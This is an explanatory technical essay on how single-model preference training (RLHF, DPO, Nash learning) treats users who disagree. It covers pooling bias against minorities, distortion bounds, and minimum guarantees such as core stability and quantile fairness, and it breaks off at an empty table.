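# Guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off users of a single AI model

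## One model for users who disagree, and what a floor means

In effect, a large language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability and then draws one. Developers usually train one model for everyone, including people who disagree about how long an answer should be or about a moral question. When users want different things from the same prompt, the training method determines how well each user's preferences are met. The usual methods favour responses that do well on average across the people who supplied the training data, but the average can be high while a minority gets almost nothing it wants. One proposed remedy is a floor, a minimum that a method guarantees to every user or group of users, judged by their own preferences.

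A policy assigns a probability to each response for each prompt. Here, the policy is the language model. For any one prompt, the policy is a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the responses. Utility is a number that measures how good a response is for a given user, according to that user's own preferences.

### How preference training works

After a model learns to continue text from the internet, developers train it further to make it useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this training into instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests; preference training, which fits it to what people like; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Users can legitimately differ about tone, length, caution or politics, and those differences affect the model mostly through preference training.

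Preference data consist of comparisons in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses per prompt. They then split each ranking into all its pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons went to a single contractor because of cost, so the data seldom show where people disagreed.

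To turn choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that every response t to a prompt s has a hidden score r(s, t), and that the chance of a person preferring t to t′ depends only on the difference:

P(t beats t′) = exp r(s, t) / [exp r(s, t) + exp r(s, t′)] = σ(r(s, t) − r(s, t′)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 2 means that people pick the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and a lead of 4 means 98%. A reward model is a neural network that learns to output these scores. Training minimizes the sum of −log σ(r(s, t⁺) − r(s, t⁻)) over all comparisons, where t⁺ is the response the person chose and t⁻ the one they rejected. Every comparison has the same weight, so a group that supplies 80% of the comparisons supplies 80% of the terms in the sum. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026)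 point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a single score treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. The resulting score is close to an average of the annotators' utilities, though pooling their comparisons distorts that average.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores. The objective, averaged over prompts, is

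expected score of π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference model, which is the same model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(t | s) / π₀(t | s)] over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those people compared, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

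The objective has an exact solution: π(t | s) = π₀(t | s) · exp(r(s, t)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) exploits it. Solving for the score gives r(s, t) = β log[π(t | s)/π₀(t | s)] + β log Z(s), and since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, the awkward term Z(s) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore drop the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons, with the loss

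−log σ(β log[π(t⁺ | s)/π₀(t⁺ | s)] − β log[π(t⁻ | s)/π₀(t⁻ | s)]).

DPO is much simpler than standard RLHF because it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning step. But it handles disagreement the same way, because it still fits one score to everyone's comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that an implicit reward is not a theory of whose preferences count.

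### Two groups and three responses

Suppose users ask a model to explain something technical. Group A, 80% of them, wants a short answer, x. Group B, the other 20%, wants the full derivation, y. An intermediate answer, z, is tolerable to both. Assume for now that we know everyone's utilities and can compare them between groups.

| What users receive | Utility for A | Utility for B | Average | Lowest |
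|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| z | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| y with probability 1/11, z with 10/11 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.636 |

Weighted by group size, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for x and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68 for z. A policy that maximizes this average always answers x, so B gets 0. If the policy must give one fixed response, z is the best choice for the worst-off group, with a floor of 0.6.

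A lottery does slightly better. Under z the worse-off group is B, and only y gives B more than 0.6, so mix in a little y, with probability p. Group A then expects 0.7(1 − p), and B expects p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p. Raising p helps B and hurts A until the two are level:

0.7 − 0.7p = 0.6 + 0.4p, so 1.1p = 0.1 and p = 1/11.

Both groups then expect 7/11, or about 0.636. No lottery can give both groups more. If we weight A's utility by 4/11 and B's by 7/11, response x scores 4/11 and y and z each score 7/11, so no mixture of the three scores above 7/11. The lower of the two groups' utilities never exceeds their weighted average, so it can't exceed 7/11 either. The max-min objective is to choose the policy whose lowest group utility is as high as possible. Here that policy is this lottery, and its average utility is 0.164 lower than x's.

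The KL penalty makes the outcome less extreme but doesn't provide a floor. Suppose the reference model gives x, y and z a probability of one third each, the reward model returns the average utilities exactly, and β is 0.1. The exact solution then puts about 77% on x, 23% on z and 0.2% on y, which gives B an expected utility of 0.14. B gets this much only because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, and the amount falls to zero as β does.

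### The unit of a floor

A floor of 0.6 in absolute utility requires utility values that comparisons can't determine. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If we add 1 to B's utilities, they become 1, 2 and 1.6 for x, y and z. Nobody's choices change, but x now gives both groups a utility of 1, so the max-min objective selects x, the response B likes least.

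Bradley–Terry sets the scale of the scores by how consistently people choose. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two corrections that almost everyone prefers, one to a spelling slip and one to dangerous medical advice. The choice frequencies are the same, so the formula treats the improvements as equally large. Choosing consistently can even hurt a group. If B's members choose so decisively that their fitted scores double, to 0, 2 and 1.2, the max-min lottery becomes x with probability 1/3 and z with 2/3, and B's utility on the original scale drops from 0.636 to 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking people what they would pay for the better response, and collected such figures for more than 25,000 pairs. Scores trained on these figures predicted held-out valuations with 56% less squared error than scores trained on plain choices. That is good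 evidence that intensity carries information, but weaker evidence about how to compare one person with another, because the calibration divides out each labeler's own spread.

A second unit avoids the comparison between people by measuring each user against that user's own range. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, rescale a user's utility as

(utility received − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible),

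so that 0 is the user's worst outcome and 1 the best. Adding a constant to someone's scores, or doubling them, now changes nothing. Their simulation shows what goes wrong otherwise. Five agents each cared about a different warehouse, an inspector could visit one at a time, and the researchers drew the size of each agent's penalties at random. Raising the lowest raw return left rescaled returns quite unequal, with a Gini index of 0.29 (0 is perfect equality), while a rule based on ranks brought the index down to 0.02.

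The drawback of rescaling is that a user who hardly cares about the answer counts as much as one for whom it matters greatly. The "best possible" also needs a definition, since it could mean the best response anyone could write or only the best policy the KL penalty allows. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the penalized version and measures by subtraction how far a group falls short of its own best policy. Subtracting removes the arbitrary constant but keeps the arbitrary scale, so two groups' shortfalls are still not comparable.

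A floor based on rank needs the least information. A quantile guarantee promises each user an outcome at least as good as a given fraction of the alternatives. Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues (2023) developed the idea for dividing goods in *Fair Division via Quantile Shares*. They note that a person's ranking of the bundles is enough to check the guarantee. Alamdari and colleagues apply the idea to policies and prove that some such floor always exists.

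Measuring by rank can reverse the result that the other units give. For a single prompt, the alternatives are all possible lotteries, which form a triangle with x, y and z at its corners. The line of lotteries that A likes exactly as much as z has 70% of the triangle's area on its worse side, so z is at least as good for A as 70% of lotteries. For B, the figure is 60%. The lottery that did best on utility, which gives y a probability of 1/11, reaches 67% for B but only 58% for A. Choosing z with certainty therefore has the higher floor in rank, at 60% compared with 58%.

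What counts as an alternative matters too. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of copies reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences. With only the three original responses, z is at least as good as two out of three for both groups. Adding seven rewordings of x makes z at least as good as nine out of ten for B but only two out of ten for A, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

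### Groups, individuals and single responses

A floor for a group's average is weaker than a floor for each of its members. B's utility of 0.6 under z could mean that every member gets 0.6, or that half get 1 and half get 0.2. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train the policy to reduce the highest average loss of any group, so their method protects groups as wholes. It uses the DPO loss, which measures how well the policy fits a group's choices rather than how satisfied its members are. Using smaller groups brings the guarantee closer to individuals but leaves fewer comparisons for learning what each group wants.

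Randomizing raises a similar difficulty. The lottery with y at 1/11 gives A an expected 0.636, but on one request in eleven A gets the long derivation, which is worth 0 to A. A floor on every response would rule out the lottery and return z, which always gives A 0.7 and the other user 0.6. A user who asks hundreds of questions may reasonably care about the expected value, but one who asks a single important question may not. Averaging over prompts hides the same problem, since a user can do well on average but badly on the one subject they ask about.

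### One lottery for everyone, or a model that knows the group

The calculations so far apply when A and B receive the same lottery. If the input identifies which group is asking, the model can answer x to A and y to B, and both get 1. Such a policy is group-conditioned, meaning that a single model's response may depend on the group. Ramesh and colleagues work in this setting, adding a description of the group to the prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues instead look for one policy that serves all groups at once.

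In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between "steerable" models, which take on a requested perspective, and "distributional" ones, whose answers match the spread of views in a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalization as steerable. Matching the population is one way to choose a shared lottery, but it doesn't guarantee a decent minimum. In the example, if everyone names a favourite response, the matching lottery gives x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2. Its average utility is 0.68, the same as z's, but B's utility is 0.2, compared with 0.6 under z.

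Conditioning the model on the user's group removes the conflict from the example, but a floor is still useful. B may supply too few comparisons for the model to learn what B wants, and the KL penalty may hold the policy away from y if the reference model rarely produces it. The group label may also be missing, or wrong for the person typing. A developer may also not want to tailor every answer, since Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that personalization narrows what people read and reinforces the views they already hold. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once, so they proposed models conditioned on groups, but cautioned that such models could still affect people outside those groups.

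## What is lost when preferences are pooled

Preference data seldom record what kind of person made each choice, so developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. This favours large groups. It also hides how strongly people feel, so the trained model can fail to maximise even average satisfaction, which pooling seems to aim for.

### One score for everyone

Let group u supply a share η_u of the comparisons, and let its members choose response t over t′ with probability p_u. In the pooled data, t then wins with probability

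p = Σ η_u p_u, summed over the groups.

If the reward model predicts that t wins with probability q, its expected loss on this pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). The slope of that loss is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)], which is zero only where q equals p. Training therefore pulls the prediction toward p, the average of the groups' choice probabilities weighted by their shares of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this as implicit averaging.

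In the earlier example, 80% of users (group A) want the short answer x and 20% (group B) want the full derivation y. If each group assigns a utility of 1 to the answer it wants and 0 to the other, A's members choose x over y with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and B's with probability 0.27. The pooled probability is 0.64, which is 0.09 from A's and 0.37 from B's. Each group's distance from the pooled probability is the other group's share of users multiplied by the 0.46 gap between the two groups' probabilities.

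One set of scores can match any pooled preference probability between two responses, but with three or more responses it usually can't match the probabilities for every pair. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a population of different Bradley–Terry choosers doesn't in general behave like a single one, so a single model fitted to their pooled choices has to give up accuracy on some pairs to gain it on others.

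The policy then exaggerates whatever majority the reward model has found. For two responses, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives

π(t)/π(t′) = [π₀(t)/π₀(t′)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a case where 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference model gives both equal probability. At β = 0.1, at the upper end of the values developers use, the trained model's odds of giving the preferred response become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Even the 0.64 in the example becomes odds of about 300 to one for x. Their remedy splits the KL penalty into one term for variety and another for closeness to the reference model. With the right weights, the policy gives each response in proportion to its support, but they got the best results from a compromise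 between that and standard training.

### How far a group can fall behind

Chakraborty and colleagues turn the averaging argument into lower bounds. They assume that a reward is the inner product of a parameter vector φ and a list of features of the response, whose length is at most D. If φ* fits the pooled data and φ_u fits group u alone, then

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / (4D).

Disagreement between two groups is measured by the total variation distance between their choices, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between the groups' choice probabilities. ε is group u's distance from some other group j, minus the largest distance that any third group has from j. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them.

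The bound rises in proportion to ε as a group's tastes diverge. As the group shrinks, 1 − η_u also rises, but only toward 1. It is 0.5 for half the population, 0.8 for a fifth and 0.99 for a hundredth, so by this measure, shrinking further does little more harm to a group that is already small. If a second group shares u's tastes, ε is zero or negative and the bound doesn't apply, even though pooling may serve both groups badly.

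A second bound concerns the alignment gap, their name for how far the policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of group u's own best policy:

alignment gap ≥ [λ / (64β²L)] · ε(1 − η_u) / D².

Here λ is small when the features barely distinguish some responses, and L is a constant from the proof. The penalty β is in the denominator because a weaker penalty lets the policy follow the wrong reward further. The direction of these effects is more certain than the exact rate, because the proof outline uses the squared error in the reward, and squaring the first bound would give [ε(1 − η_u)]², which is smaller than the first power in the theorem.

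Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward. They prove that such training can't give every group its own ideal, but no shared policy can do that when groups disagree. Even the max-min lottery left A with 0.636, when its best response was worth 1. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a fairer shared policy exists.

### A test with simulated users

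Chakraborty and colleagues tested how pooling affects a reward model by mixing two groups' choices in different ratios and measuring how well a single model predicted each group's choices. The last column of the table gives the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Both groups weighted equally | Weighted by training ratio |
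|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the harm to the minority appears while the imbalance is still small. At 2:1 the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would, and at 10:1 it gets 58% of them wrong. The majority gains only about five points in accuracy. A developer who tested the model on data with the same mix as the training set would hardly notice this harm, because overall accuracy is 0.689 at 10:1 and 0.686 when the groups are equal in size.

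GPT-4 simulated the users, making choices from a prompt that described each group's preferences, so everyone in a group wanted the same thing. Real groups are less uniform, so the drop might be smaller or less sudden. Human data offers some support for the pattern. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites studies in which models predicted majority annotators well but mispredicted minority annotators. It also points out that someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

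A smaller experiment shows that a group can lose out even when nobody opposes what it wants. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted a positive tone and 20% wanted brevity. Neither group cared about the other's wish, and a review can be both positive and short. Training on the pooled reward still produced long positive reviews, while the researchers' max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

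### Why pooling can miss the average

A majority that barely cares can outweigh a minority that cares a great deal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with two options. For 70% of users the first option is better by 1 unit of utility, and for the other 30% it is worse by M units. The average advantage of the first option is 0.7 − 0.3M, which is negative once M exceeds 7/3. But in the pooled comparisons the first option wins with probability

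0.7σ(1) + 0.3σ(−M),

and the first term alone is 0.51. However large M becomes, the reward model still ranks the first option higher. A person can't choose the second option more than 100% of the time, so beyond some point stronger feelings leave no trace in the data.

Aouad and colleagues also show that when rewards are linear in the features and the feature differences follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward is a weighted average of the users' utilities. Each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. That variance is 0.25 for a user who is indifferent between two responses and 0.018 for one whose utilities for them differ by 4. Users with the clearest preferences therefore get the least weight per unit of utility.

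Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model does have a consistent outcome, but it comes from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that, with unlimited data and a free score for every response, the fitted scores rank responses by this count. At the minimum of the loss, the predicted and actual win rates of each response must agree, so

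Borda(t) = average over alternatives z of σ(r(t) − r(z)).

The right-hand side rises with r(t), so the response with the higher Borda count has the higher score. DPO follows the same order. Shirali and colleagues prove that, relative to the reference model, it most raises the probability of the responses with the highest Borda counts.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the result with summaries of three lengths. One third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0, and another third have the reverse preference. The last third value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short each average 1.33 and medium averages 1, yet medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons against either rival and comes first by Borda count, which Shirali and colleagues regard as promoting mediocrity. Here the Borda winner happens to raise the minimum, because a medium summary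 gives everyone 1, whereas any mixture of long and short gives the last third nothing. But Borda count does not always favour the worst-off. When the choice is between x, y and z, the short answer x has the highest Borda count, at 58% compared with 54% for the compromise z, and B gets 0.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer shows people. Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities behind answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, then kept those utilities fixed while varying how often each answer would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda order for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. Collecting more comparisons from the same skewed selection wouldn't fix the problem.

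### Repairs aimed at the average

Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of choice, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. If they have two comparisons from each person and know which belong together, they can estimate how much users disagree and adjust DPO's loss accordingly.

If someone from every user type judges every pair, the ranking by average utility can be recovered exactly. Suppose type u's utility for t exceeds its utility for t′ by Δ_u. The odds that all types choose t, rather than all choosing t′, are the product of exp(Δ_u) over the types, which equals exp(Σ Δ_u). Unanimous verdicts thus follow a Bradley–Terry model based on total utility, and training on them alone gives the right ranking. In a test on Llama-3-8B with simulated types who liked long, short or medium texts, this training raised DPO's agreement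 with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%. But with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that gives the right ranking in the limit must discard every comparison on which the types disagree, and those comparisons matter most for setting a floor.

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues requires no information about individuals. Standard training fits how often one response beats another, but the sign estimator uses only which of them wins more than half the time. It does this by replacing the usual loss with one that counts wrongly predicted choices. If users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response with the higher average utility wins the majority, so the estimator recovers the average ranking. On choices by simulated personas modelled on real people, whose preferences needn't be symmetric, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences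 from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°.

The symmetry assumption is hard to satisfy when a population includes minorities, because a small group with distinctive tastes skews the distribution unless an equal group with opposite tastes balances it. In the 70/30 example, the majority still prefers the first option, so the sign estimator gives the same wrong result. Even when it works perfectly, the estimator targets the population average, which does not guarantee a minimum for the worst-off users.

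### Distortion and Nash learning

If exact recovery is out of reach, one can still ask how far below the best average a method might fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves,

taken for the worst possible population, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average they could have had. When the policy must stay within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, the best achievable average is subject to the same limit.

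They let utilities run from 0 to 1 and suppose that each user chooses t over t′ with probability σ(β[u(t) − u(t′)]). Here β is not the KL penalty but a measure of how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 4, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 98% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

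for every number of responses. This is 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.07 at β = 4 and 5.00 at β = 10. More reliable choosers make the problem worse, because the noise in people's choices is what carries information about intensity.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison comes out even. At β = 4, for instance, about 2% of users might value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 98% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The two groups offset each other, so every response beats every other half the time. The special response has an average utility of 0.020 and each of the others has 0.0098. But the data can't be used to tell which response is special, so a method choosing among many responses will almost always miss it.

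Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest distortion that this argument allows. It replaces the single score with a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a random user picks the better answer. NLHF looks for a lottery over answers that no other permitted lottery beats on average. Such a lottery exists even when majority preferences form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a.

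The guarantee follows in two steps. NLHF's lottery wins at least half the time against the lottery with the best average. Gölz and colleagues also show that the first lottery's win rate, minus one half, is at most

β[L · (its average utility) − ℓ · (its rival's average utility)],

where L = 1/4 is the slope of σ at an even choice and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. Since the win rate is at least one half, this expression can't be negative, and the best average is at most L/ℓ times NLHF's. That ratio is exactly the factor above, with or without a KL limit.

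RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this setting, do worse than NLHF. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at most the square of NLHF's factor, which is 4.3 at β = 4. For large β it can reach about β, twice NLHF's. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in β. In the example that proves this, people compare responses a and b almost entirely with a third response, c. Most users like c best and get a little from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. That minority can make b win against c slightly more often than a does in the pooled comparisons, so b gets the higher score. If the reference model almost never produces c, the KL limit leaves the policy with only a and b, and it produces b, which gives nearly all users nothing.

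*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, makes this look less alarming. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference model produces. When the two match and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. The paper concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down, but it judges success by the average across all users.

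### A high average with a low floor

In the example, x beats y 64% of the time and z 53% of the time, so without a KL limit NLHF always outputs x. This gives an average utility of 0.8, the highest possible. There is therefore no distortion for this population, even though B gets 0.

How much a high average protects a group depends on the group's size. If utilities can't exceed 1, the average is W and the group has share η, the group's own average is at least

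[W − (1 − η)] / η,

provided this is positive. An overall average of 0.9 secures 0.5 for a group of 20%. For a group of 1%, even an average of 0.99 secures nothing, because everyone else could be getting 1.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show the same problem in a model where each person's utility is linear in the features of a response. The policy with the highest total utility then depends only on the average of people's preferences. If everyone values formality at 0.2, the average is the same as if 60% value it at 1 and 40% at −1. The best policy for the average is therefore the same too, but in the second case 40% of users get the opposite of what they want. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that for this kind of reason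 NLHF's guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups, and they obtain a guarantee for each group by letting the policy depend on group membership.

A proof by Shirali and colleagues supports keeping the average anyway. It shows that if the ranking of responses must be the same for every set of scores consistent with people's choices, the only way to combine users' scores for a response is a weighted sum. This rules out max-min on raw scores, because adding an arbitrary constant to one user's scores can change the ranking. But the proof covers only rules that combine users' scores for one response at a time. It doesn't exclude a floor that measures each user against their own best and worst outcomes, or by rank, because such a floor also uses their scores for other responses.

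Guaranteeing a minimum requires better data than anonymous comparisons. Halpern and colleagues contrast a population that is indifferent between two responses with one that splits evenly into two camps with strong, opposite preferences. With one comparison per person, both produce a 50/50 result, but either response would do for the first population and fail half of the second. Under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of user and how common each is. Rankings like those the InstructGPT contractors gave already provide several comparisons per person, as long as the developer keeps each person's comparisons together.

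## Minimum guarantees that always exist

Even if a developer knew exactly what every user wanted, some of those wishes would conflict. Some policy can still guarantee everyone a minimum, but its size depends on how it is measured. As a share of each user's own best utility, the largest minimum that holds for every population of n users is 1/n, which is almost nothing for a model with millions of users. By rank, some policy is at least as good for every user as about 37% of all possible policies, however many users there are, although a policy can rank well for a user and still give that user very little. Both guarantees rely on randomizing. If everyone must get the same fixed response, a lone user's guarantee by rank also falls to 1/n.

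### An equal share of the best outcome

A developer can guarantee each user the 1/n share by picking one of the n users at random for each request and giving the response that user likes best. If each user's lowest utility is set to zero, a user whose best response is worth M gets M with probability 1/n and at least zero otherwise, so their expected utility is at least M/n. This argument doesn't require comparing utilities between users. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) proves the same result for agents who repeatedly choose one option together.

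This guarantee still holds when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is limited. Each user has a best policy within the limit. Picking one of these n policies uniformly at random also stays within the limit, because the divergence of a mixture is never more than the average divergence of its parts. Each user then gets at least 1/n of the highest utility they could get within the limit.

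No rule can guarantee every user more than 1/n in every population. Suppose n users each value a different response at 1 and everything else at 0. The probabilities of these responses add up to at most 1, so at least one response has a probability of 1/n or less, and the user who wants it gets an expected value of at most 1/n. Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* to show that their guarantee is as strong as possible. In federated learning, several parties train one model together without sharing their data, so, like the users of a language model, they must all use the same model.

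The random draw wastes utility because it never picks a compromise answer. Of ten users in the running example, eight are in group A and want the short answer x, and two are in group B and want the derivation y. The draw gives x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2, so expected utility is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A lottery that gives x with probability 1/3 and the intermediate answer z with probability 2/3 keeps A at 0.8 and raises B to 0.4.

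Core stability rules out such waste and extends the share to coalitions. A policy π is core-stable if there is no coalition S and no other policy π′ for which

(|S|/n) · u_i(π′) ≥ u_i(π) for every member i of S, with strict inequality for at least one.

A coalition with 30% of the users can object only if another policy would help some of its members and hurt none, even after each member's utility from that policy is cut to 30%. For a coalition of one, this condition guarantees the 1/n share. For a coalition of everyone, it means that no other policy helps some users without hurting others (Pareto optimality). If a fraction α of users have identical tastes, each of them gets at least α times their best possible utility.

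Chaudhury and colleagues prove that maximizing the product of everyone's utilities gives a core-stable result when the utilities are concave. Expected utility is linear in a lottery's probabilities, so the proof covers lotteries. Let π* maximize the sum of log u_i, which is the same as maximizing the product. Shifting a small probability from π* to any other policy π′ can't raise that sum, so its slope in that direction is at most zero:

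Σ [u_i(π′) − u_i(π*)] / u_i(π*) ≤ 0, and therefore Σ u_i(π′)/u_i(π*) ≤ n.

If a coalition S could object, every member's ratio u_i(π′)/u_i(π*) would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be higher. The |S| ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible. For the ten users above, the product is highest at the lottery that gives x probability 1/3 and z probability 2/3. A's 0.8 equals the share that core stability guarantees to 80% of users, and B's 0.4 is twice its guaranteed share.

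The parties' utilities are not concave in a neural network's weights, so for networks the paper proves only an approximate guarantee against nearby models. In one of the paper's image-classification experiments, with three parties, training on the product of utilities raised the worst-off party's utility to 1.63, from 0.25 under ordinary federated averaging. The other two parties' utilities fell from 3.25 to 3.17 and from 3.46 to 3.32. Utility there is a constant minus the party's loss, so the size of the improvement depends partly on the constant.

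### A rank that doesn't depend on the number of users

A floor measured by rank can avoid shrinking as users are added. Alamdari and colleagues call a policy π q-quantile fair if, for every user i,

vol{π′ : u_i(π′) ≤ u_i(π)} ≥ q · vol{all policies}.

Here vol is volume, so the user must find π at least as good as a fraction q of all policies. The paper also describes the condition as being in each user's "top q-fraction", which is a different condition. A policy in the top 37% is at least as good as 63% of the others, but the formula with q = 37% requires only 37%. The theorem supports the formula's version, showing that for every set of users some policy meets it with q of at least 1/e, or about 36.8%.

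The proof treats each policy as a point. For a system that acts over many steps, the coordinates are the long-run frequencies with which it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a flat-sided shape called the occupancy polytope. With a single prompt and three responses, this shape is the triangle of lotteries from the first section. A user's expected utility is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the policies a user likes exactly as much as a given policy lie on a flat surface, and those the user likes less all lie on one side of it.

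Now take the centroid, the average of all the points in the polytope. For any user, the flat surface through the centroid separates the policies that are worse from those that are better. Grünbaum's inequality, a theorem from geometry, states that when a flat cut passes through the centroid of a convex body in d dimensions, each side has at least

(d/(d + 1))^d ≥ 1/e

of the volume. The smallest possible piece is the pointed end of a cone. A cone's centroid lies 1/(d + 1) of the way up from its base, so the part above the cut is a smaller copy of the cone, scaled by d/(d + 1), with that factor to the power d as its share of the volume. In a triangle the share is 4/9, and in higher dimensions it falls toward 1/e. Every user therefore finds the centroid at least as good as 1/e of all policies. The number of users never enters the argument, because the same point works for any direction in which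 someone's utility might increase.

For a single prompt, the centroid gives every response the same probability, regardless of users' preferences. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a very poor choice, so they also look for the policy with the highest q. For a given q, each user's threshold is the utility that a fraction q of policies do not exceed. Because expected utility is linear, a linear program can efficiently check whether any policy gives every user at least their threshold. They use binary search to find the highest q for which such a policy exists. Among the policies that meet that q, they pick the one with the highest total utility.

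In the running example, a target of 60% requires a utility of 0.648 for A and 0.6 for B, and z meets both. A target of 65% requires 0.675 for A and 0.626 for B, but B can get at most 0.61 if A gets 0.675. The search ends at 63.6%, where y has a probability of about 0.05 and z has a probability of 0.95.

| Lottery | Probabilities of x, y, z | Utility for A | Utility for B | Rank for A | Rank for B |
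|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of a random user | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 87% | 7% |
| Highest product of utilities | 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 87% | 27% |
| Centroid | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 46% | 47% |
| Highest minimum rank | 0, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 64% | 64% |

The thresholds are the hard part to compute because they depend on volumes. Alamdari and colleagues estimated them in their simulation from 500,000 random policies. A language model has far too many possible responses for a developer to practically sample random lotteries over all of them, so the developer would have to work with a short list of candidates. It is also hard to maximize the number of users who reach a given rank when not everyone can reach it. For a fixed rank above 7/8, this problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is likely to solve every case.

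### How much a rank is worth

Rank can be a poor guide to utility. Suppose there are m users and m responses, and each user wants a different response and values all the others at 0. The equal lottery has the best floor, and it gives every user a utility of 1/m. Alamdari and colleagues use this case to argue that no floor above 1/e is always possible, but by their formula the equal lottery is at least as good as 1 − (1 − 1/m)^(m−1) of all policies, which is about 63% for large m. The best floor does approach 1/e in the reverse case, where each user dislikes a different response and values all the others at 1. The equal lottery again has the best floor and gives every user a utility of 1 − 1/m, but its rank is only (1 − 1/m)^(m−1).

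| Preferences | Users and responses | Each user's utility | Each user's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
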